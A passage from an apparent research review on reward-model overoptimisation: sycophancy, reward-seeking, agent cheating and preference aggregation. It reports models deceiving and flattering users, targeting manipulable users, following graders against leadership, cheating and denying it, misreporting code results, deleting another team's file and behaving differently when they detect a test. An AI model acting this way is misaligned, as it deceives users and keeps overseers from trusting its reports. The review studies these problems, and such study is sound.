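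Besides becoming more fluent, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence on the reading questions and built consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some passed the simple tests people wrote to check them but failed others. People would presumably have caught some of these errors with more time, but anyone labelling thousands of outputs also works under a time limit.

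Suppose that during training, judges keep accepting 90% of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 64%. Being correct then raises an answer's chance of acceptance by only 26 percentage points, down from 50. The reward for being correct has roughly halved, although the judges and their instructions are the same. Wang's experiment with school mathematics showed that a policy can mislead language-model judges in the same way.

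### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A policy trained on such preferences therefore has some incentive to be sycophantic.

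OpenAI saw the result in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update because it considered this behaviour a safety concern, particularly for people's mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

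OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

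OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. A policy that gains approval by flattery will do well on both. The expert testers came closest to judging quality independently, and they were the ones who noticed something wrong.

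### Learning which users to flatter

A policy can also learn to flatter only the people who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Spot checks can miss this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible users.

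*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) looked at whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such a strategy. The simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. Summaries of earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a reasonable answer.

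Every analysed checkpoint from these training runs agreed with at least a fifth of the trusting users' delusions. The policy's reasoning rarely explained why it contradicted some users and not others. A developer who monitored the reasoning would therefore have missed much of the problem, even though the reasoning was in plain language.

The researchers then kept the policy's weights fixed and had another language model repeatedly rewrite the policy's instructions to raise the same reward. The resulting instructions described the strategy explicitly. Deleting those passages made the policy less sycophantic and improved its true reward, although the model that deleted them had been told which behaviour to look for. For open-ended tasks, this could be a way to find out, with little compute, what a reward encourages before training a policy on it. The experiment can't show how common such incentives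 are in practice, because the researchers built this one into the reward.

### When a model acts on its beliefs about the grader

A policy can fail in any of these ways without knowing that it is being graded. The model that put "galactic" in nearly every story, for example, could have learned the habit this way. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that.

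*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this *reward-seeking*. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a system that monitors a deployed model.

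Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is a motive. The researchers' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can have either without the other. A coding model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will score the result. A reward-seeking model might behave well because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

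In that case, its outputs would look the same as those of a model that aimed to do what its developers intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader's preferences. They trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers written as if the new belief were true, because a capable model might disbelieve a description in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

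Changing only the belief about the grader would have left the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred style *f* and a developer that preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

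grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the developer prefers it.

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader when the two disagree. The researchers also compared the grader with users and with a fictional European law.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. The corresponding gap between two other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to any preference it read about.

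The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
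| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, against the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. Its rate of 87% was close to what it had been before it read any of the documents, which suggests it may already have expected graders to reward finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

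Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original version of one model to 86 in the trained version. For the other model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately got the impression that this second model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

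This is good evidence that the method detects something real, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, the model might not be reward-seeking, or it might have failed to absorb the beliefs.

Reward-seeking would make it harder to tell whether a repair to a reward model had worked. When developers penalise a trick, a reward-seeking policy may stop using it only where it predicts the penalty will apply. Quality would then improve in the developers' tests, but might not in conversations the policy predicted would go ungraded. Such a policy could also deliberately look for the reward model's errors, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

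### Has cheating fallen?

The newest models cheat much less often in some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

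The test covers more than tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Not all models have low cheating rates, and Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures compare models with one another and don't show a trend by themselves. Better evidence of a fall comes from OpenAI, which ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But Sol was a poor starting point, because the evaluation organisation METR had recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for it than for any other public model tested in the same way. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security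 Institute also found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

One explanation for the improvement is that developers have learned to train models not to cheat. OpenAI credits changes throughout development, from its initial training data to its grading in reinforcement learning. If that is right, it is an engineering success, at least for cheating that developers can recognise and penalise.

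Models also increasingly recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher added one line to a coding task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so the whole improvement can't be due to recognising an explicit announcement, though the model may have suspected a test anyway. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

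Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests of Astra can establish.

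Some cheating may also have been harder to see. peralice examined some of Fable 5.2's apparently honest solutions and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its code in ways that concealed what the code did. In peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found the same low rate for both. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

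Other agents' behaviour also affects how often a model cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

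### How much carries over to open-ended tasks

Cheating in a coding task usually leaves evidence, such as an altered test, a deleted file or a misreported number, so developers can check for it and penalise it. Flattering feedback on a short story may break no rule, and someone has to judge whether the praise was deserved. Progress against cheating in agent tasks is therefore only a weak reason to expect the same progress against sycophancy. Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's result was 17.0%, close to its cheating rate, but we can't tell from one model whether the two rise and fall together.

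The findings on reward-seeking may not carry over directly either. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but, in ordinary conversation, follow simple habits that please users. One of their tests combined programming with a moral dilemma, and the growth in grader-following there was smaller and less certain. But they scored only the style of the code, not the moral answers.

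The most direct evidence for open-ended tasks is still the GPT-4o episode and the experiments on user feedback. There, a policy could learn to please people because pleasing answers earned more reward, whether or not it had any beliefs about a grader. The contrastive method could test whether such beliefs also matter. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader likes praise and writers want candour, train another on the reverse, and compare the two copies' feedback on the same stories.

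## Is there a single true quality to learn when people disagree?

The idea of overoptimisation assumes that outputs have a true quality, which optimisation can lower. For an open-ended task, that quality might be a fact about each output that judges measure badly. It might instead differ between people or groups, or be partly undefined, so that for some pairs of outputs "which is better?" has no correct answer. Developers need to know which applies, because better measurement helps only if there is something definite to measure.

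### When the labels are bad measurements

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters do something similar when they label outputs on unfamiliar or value-laden subjects. Removing the least consistent raters from the paper's data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

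Consistency is a useful check, but it doesn't prove that a label is valid. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. The developer should rewrite the instructions if raters disagree for that reason, but clearer instructions won't help if they understand the word the same way and want different things.

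Even a complete record of one person's choices doesn't determine what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their errors of reasoning. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner. Suppose a rater picks a flattering review of their story over a candid one. They may value praise and have chosen well, or they may value candour and have been misled by the flattery. More choices of the same kind would fit both explanations.

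Choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour doesn't settle what they want. Someone who wants praise and pursues it behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid praise and always does the opposite of what would achieve their aims, and a program describing the second person needs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than several absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do for no reason.

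This last claim is a conjecture, and critics have replied that, by the same reasoning, physicists couldn't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. Even if the critics are right, the problem of the reversed preferences remains. But people routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they have made, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which preferences are plausible and which decisions are reasonable. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could derive them from behaviour alone.

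Reward models already rely on such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random and more common when two outputs are close in quality, so when a trick fools most raters, the formula counts their choices as a real preference. A developer could reasonably assume instead that a choice made with plenty of time and evidence reveals more about what someone wants than a hurried one, but the developer has to supply that assumption.

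### What one reward model learns from people who differ

Now suppose everyone knows what they want and chooses without error, but they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their pooled choices ranks outputs by *Borda count*. An output's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

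Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. The table adds made-up figures for how much each group benefits from two possible answers.

| Answer | Benefit to high-income users (80%) | Benefit to low-income users (20%) | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
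|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% |

The reward model scores the answer without the grant higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. This gap would be the same whether the low-income students' benefit were 10 or 10,000, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model's ranking does match that one if people's differences act like the same random noise on every output. They also acknowledge that favouring whoever feels most strongly has its own dangers.

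The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two outputs, but with three it can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against each rival, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. A reward model fitted to all three pairs would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other head to head.

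B may still be the better choice, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The influence of C is harder to defend. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, the reward model would have ranked A first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. When developers retrain a reward model on fresh outputs, those other answers come from the policy.

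### Preferences that go in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. Three readers rank three stories as follows:

| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would have to rate A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three stories the same score and predict an even split on each pair.

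This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. They estimated by simulation that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three outputs produce a cycle. As the number of outputs grows, the probability that some of them form a cycle approaches 1.

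That last result assumes that people's rankings are independent draws from a random process in which no output is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real readers agree far more than this. For instance, they rank almost any story above gibberish. A cycle among mediocre stories would also do little harm if one story still beat all the others, but Liu, Long and colleagues show that such a winner is unlikely under the same assumption.

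They favour an alternative called *Nash learning*, which predicts the winner of each pair without scoring each output. It trains a policy to do as well as possible against the strongest rival policy. For the three readers, the resulting policy would write each story a third of the time. In the 60/40 example, it would always give answer A, whereas a policy trained to maximise the reward model's score would always give B.

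Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two methods by the average benefit they guarantee. They describe standard training as serving a "mythical user" whose tastes best fit everyone's pooled choices. In their model, each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula. If people choose an answer with benefit 1 over one with benefit 0 99.3% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average benefit.

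Nash learning reaches essentially the best possible guarantee. Standard training with a KL limit can do far worse, and its worst case gets exponentially worse as people's choices become less random. These worst-case results don't measure how much a typical population loses. Nash learning depends on a learned model of people's choices, so a policy could still exploit that model's errors.

### Learning more than one score

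If people differ on what counts as quality, a developer can try to learn the differences. *Distributional* reward models predict a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using a score near the bottom of the distributional model's range for each answer cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

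Pessimism makes sense when a low score may mean that an answer is dangerous, but less so for fiction. Estimating the range is also difficult because comparisons alone don't determine both its centre and its width. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels so that both can be estimated.

*Pluralistic* methods instead train several reward models that disagree in roughly the proportions people do. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. A single reward model that always picks A treats that 70% as 100%, a squared error of 0.09. Two reward models, one favouring A with a weight of 0.7 and the other favouring B with a weight of 0.3, together have no error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) found that two to four reward models matched the division of opinion in four datasets better than any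 single reward model used this way could. A developer could train a policy against each reward model, then let users choose a policy or assign one at random to each request.

These reward models need not correspond to real groups of people. If people split evenly between A and B, and also between C and D, those who prefer A might be the ones who prefer C or the ones who prefer D. Anonymous comparisons look the same in both cases, so Halpern and colleagues aim only to match the proportion of people who prefer each option. They compared the models' rankings of 100 outputs per prompt but did not train policies against the models, so the experiment doesn't show how much each could be optimised against before becoming unreliable.

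*Personalised* reward models predict what one user wants. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared scores and a set of weights for each person, so it doesn't have to learn each person's tastes from scratch. For example, if two of the shared scores measured warmth and detail, one user might weight them 0.8 and 0.2 and another the reverse. The method then uses the personal reward models as members of a jury. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also learns shared directions of preference, but from anonymous feedback.

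Predicting individual tastes is still hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Reward models trained on the benchmark's own data by five methods, most of them designed for personalisation, were right only 49% to 68% of the time.

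The general-purpose models did not see the user's history, so their success mainly shows how much personal criteria overlap with general quality. Human graders also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful overall. The dataset handicapped the personalised methods by including only one question per user, so the results don't establish how well personalisation could work with a long record of someone's choices. Such a record would also help a policy learn what flatters that person, as earlier experiments with simulated users found.

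*Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a different objection, that even a method that allows for diversity can end up selecting one target when several answers were acceptable. This can happen even with a single user, who may find two very different stories equally worth reading or be unable to rank them.

### When neither work is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she calls such things *on a par*, and her examples include a career in accounting and one in skydiving. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes her description of such options as very different in kind but "in the same neighborhood of value".

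Her *small-improvement argument* starts with a comic story and a tragic one, neither better than the other. Replacing a flat joke in the comic story with a funnier one improves it, yet most of us wouldn't conclude that it must now be better than the tragic story. If the two originals had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So the originals weren't equal, although neither was better.

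A single score can't represent this pattern. If the tragic story scores 7 and neither story is better, the comic one must also score 7. The improved comic story then scores more than 7 and ranks above the tragic one. Kangyu Wang makes the general point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that any system that maximises one score assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

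Optimisation can make this technical defect matter in practice. Suppose one joke raises the comic story's score to 7.1, while the tragic story scores 7.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.5% of readers would prefer the comic story. But if a policy starts out equally likely to write either story and is trained with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.02, the ideal policy would write the comic one 99.3% of the time.

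Some philosophers reply that the gap is *ignorance*, meaning that one story is better or the two are equal, but we can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, hold that it is *vagueness*, because "better than" has no sharp boundary, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. Chang's answer relies partly on her chaining argument. She imagines a tragic story so bad that it is clearly worse than the comic one, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the original tragic story. She argues that no tiny step could make comparable stories incomparable, so every version, including the original, must be comparable with the comic story. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

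The dispute matters less to a developer than it might seem, because several scores can represent a range of acceptable judgements that a single score can't. Suppose a story's quality is a weighted average of humour and depth, and any weight on humour from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable.

| Story | Humour | Depth | Quality at weight 0.4 | Quality at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragic | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
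| Comic | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Comic, improved | 8.3 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

The improved comic story beats the original at every acceptable weight, but it beats the tragic one only at some of them. If several weights seem acceptable only because we don't know enough, one of them is correct and further evidence might reveal it. If the cause is vagueness or parity, no weight is uniquely correct, and a developer who picks one is making a choice that more data couldn't settle. Wang also suggests using an ensemble to identify such cases, though only as a concept.

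### What still counts as corruption

Even without a single true quality, we can say that optimisation has corrupted a policy if its outputs get worse by every acceptable standard. Readers who prefer comedy and readers who prefer tragedy can agree that a policy has gone wrong when it puts "galactic" in nearly every story. People who want different kinds of medical advice still don't want false claims in it. Flattery is harder to classify because some people enjoy it, but if a policy praises the same story more when the prompt suggests the reader wrote it, its praise is no longer an honest assessment of the story.

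Other changes are open to dispute. Dropping the Pell Grant from the chatbot's answers improves them if quality is judged by majority vote, but makes them worse if it is judged by average benefit. Suppose a policy moves from the tragic story to the original comic one. If an experiment's gold reward gives humour a weight of 0.6, measured quality would rise from 5.6 to 6.4. If the weight is 0.4, it would fall from 6.4 to 5.6, and the researchers would call the change overoptimisation.

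## Can creative writing be trained against a reward model?

Most reward models are barely better than chance at predicting which of two pieces of writing people prefer when neither contains obvious mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, including poems, stories and advertisements. Texts with serious grammatical or factual errors were excluded, as were pairs in which one text was much longer than the other. Trained annotators scored each text for creative quality, and a pair was included only if at least two of three favoured the same text.

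Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 language-model judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators must have matched the final labels at least two thirds of the time on average, because at least two out of three voted for each label.

One reward model did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning, which is doubtful for several reasons. The other two reward models that reason scored between 50% and 63%, and reasoning gave the language-model judges no consistent advantage. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning cut the accuracy of their trained story judge from about 78% to 72%. The English labels also reflect the taste of only four annotators.

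Training on judgements of writing helps. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained a scorer on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them. The scorer matched people's choices 74.3% of the time, averaged over five datasets. One dataset, which compares machine text with human text, raises that average because the scorer got 99.8% of it right. It averaged 68% on the other four. A commercial detector of AI-written text, which doesn't measure quality, scored 65.0% overall, slightly more than the best language-model judge.

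*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, picking the best of four stories for the same prompt. The table compares the four tests.

| Test | Whose choices | Guessing | Best language-model judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, English pairs | Four trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% | 78% |
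| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Experts in four datasets, a crowd in one | 50% | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly language models, checked by people | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

For comparison, three professional annotators who judged stories for Motwani and colleagues agreed with one another on 77% to 85% of pairs. The best reward models are therefore not far below the rate at which these annotators agreed, though the tests used different pairs. The judges in the table are models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

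### Choosing better stories than a model usually writes

A scorer with this sort of accuracy can improve writing if the optimisation is light. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model produce 20 edited versions of each draft, then used their scorer to choose one. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen edit, a random edit and the original draft from 1 (best) to 3. The chosen edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the originals. Choosing one version out of 20 is much lighter optimisation than a typical reinforcement-learning run.

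Motwani and colleagues found that a language model can choose good stories from its own output without a separate scorer. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and selected the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 picked the selected story over a single attempt more than half the time, even when Qwen3-4B had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter version.

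They call this advantage the *generation-verification gap*. For a choice between two stories, they prove that

gap = average difference in quality × judge's skill.

The judge's skill is how far its chance of picking the better of two stories exceeds 50%, with larger differences in quality counting for more. Suppose a model writes stories of quality 4 and quality 6 equally often. Two of its stories differ by 2 points half the time, so the average difference is 1. If the judge picks the better story 70% of the time when they differ, its skill is 0.2. Keeping the story it prefers from each pair then raises average quality by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, from 5 to 5.2.

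A positive gap also means training can help. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small enough step of idealised KL-penalised training on the judge's choices raises true quality, at a rate of half the gap. Further steps help only if the gap stays positive as the policy changes. The gap falls to zero if the policy's stories all become equally good or if the judge can no longer distinguish better ones from worse, and turns negative if the judge starts to favour the worse ones.

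### Adding one criterion every 100 steps

Motwani and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model levelled off between 55% and 65% within a few hundred steps. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained strings of stray symbols.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.

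The rubric also grows during training. It starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and gains another every 100 steps. Plot comes next, then character, and originality comes last, at step 1,200. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. At step 400, for example, the newly added fifth criterion counts for 50% of the reward and the other four for 12.5% each.

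The researchers based the 100-step interval on a separate experiment, in which they trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding a new criterion at that point should keep most of the gain and avoid the decline.

The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately. For the win rates, GPT-5.2 compared each policy's stories with the original model's. The scores come from a benchmark that requires each story to include ten set elements. The original model scored 77.0 on it.

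| Training method | Win rate over the original model | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Growing rubric, scores | 55.7% | 79.6 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 80.9 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons and a KL penalty | 50.5% | 78.6 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing pairs. Growing the rubric probably helped too, since three more runs that added the criteria in random order had win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%, compared with 69.6% for a fixed rubric with comparisons. But the fixed rubric did better on the second benchmark. The order of the criteria seems to matter little. With the full method, the policy was still improving after 1,000 steps, and its win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300. Adding a KL penalty eliminated the gain in win rate.

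### How much the improvement means

The human study is the best evidence that the gains were real. Three professional annotators, all native English speakers, each compared 500 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from the trained policy and one from the original model, in random order, and the annotators didn't know which was which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They preferred it least often for coherence, at 61.5%. A statistical check found no sign that the annotators favoured longer stories.

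The judge used in training was only a frozen copy of the small model that the policy started from. A flawed judge can therefore support real improvement for more than 1,000 steps, at least when developers keep changing what it judges. Changing the criteria requires no new human labels, but it doesn't correct the judge. If the judge is bad at recognising what makes a story moving, adding a criterion about dialogue won't make it better at that. The experiment also ended 100 steps after the last criterion was added, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer runs out of criteria.

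The original model was also weak. People compared the trained policy only with that 4-billion-parameter model, not with good authors or the policy trained on a fixed rubric. In GPT-5.2's comparisons, the trained policy beat an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family only 27.9% of the time, up from 1.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score, 40.0 compared with 40.8.

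The paper prints stories from before and after training for two prompts. All four end by spelling out a lesson, although one of the training criteria was that a story avoid "moralizing conclusions". Two prompts are too few to measure how often this happens, but they suggest that the flaw can persist despite a 70.5% win rate.

### Losing variety

A reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories. If it gives each of 100 stories 8 out of 10, the average is 8 whether the stories are all different or all use the same plot. Raychev and colleagues' gold model missed a repeated opening line for a similar reason.

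Comparing stories in pairs doesn't restore variety once a policy has lost it. If the policy wrote eight nearly identical stories, each would win about half its comparisons. None would have an advantage, so the reward wouldn't push the policy back towards variety. Training would also stall, because the judge would find no differences in quality.

Motwani and colleagues measured variety by *entropy*, which is how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next words. The growing rubric with comparisons preserved 93% of the original entropy, while the fixed rubric with scores preserved 73%. The growing rubric with comparisons also reduced phrase repetition below the original model's level. These results are encouraging, but both measures concern wording, and a policy can vary its wording while reusing the same plot.

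When the researchers added a reward bonus for stories unlike the others written for the same prompt, the win rate fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, but the score on the second benchmark rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

Language models also start out more predictable than people. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found this consistently when comparing human-written stories with continuations by 28 models. The difference was larger for models trained to follow instructions or to reason than for versions without that training, and larger in creative writing than in practical texts. Sui attributes the difference to developers training models to avoid uncertain outputs because these are more likely to be false, which makes sense for factual writing but not for fiction.

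Models can be predictable without resembling one another, but Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models from different companies share many mannerisms. They also cite studies in which people who used language models came up with more similar ideas. If so, switching between models won't restore much variety for readers, and a judge model from another company may not penalise the shared habits.

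### Why novelty is hard to reward

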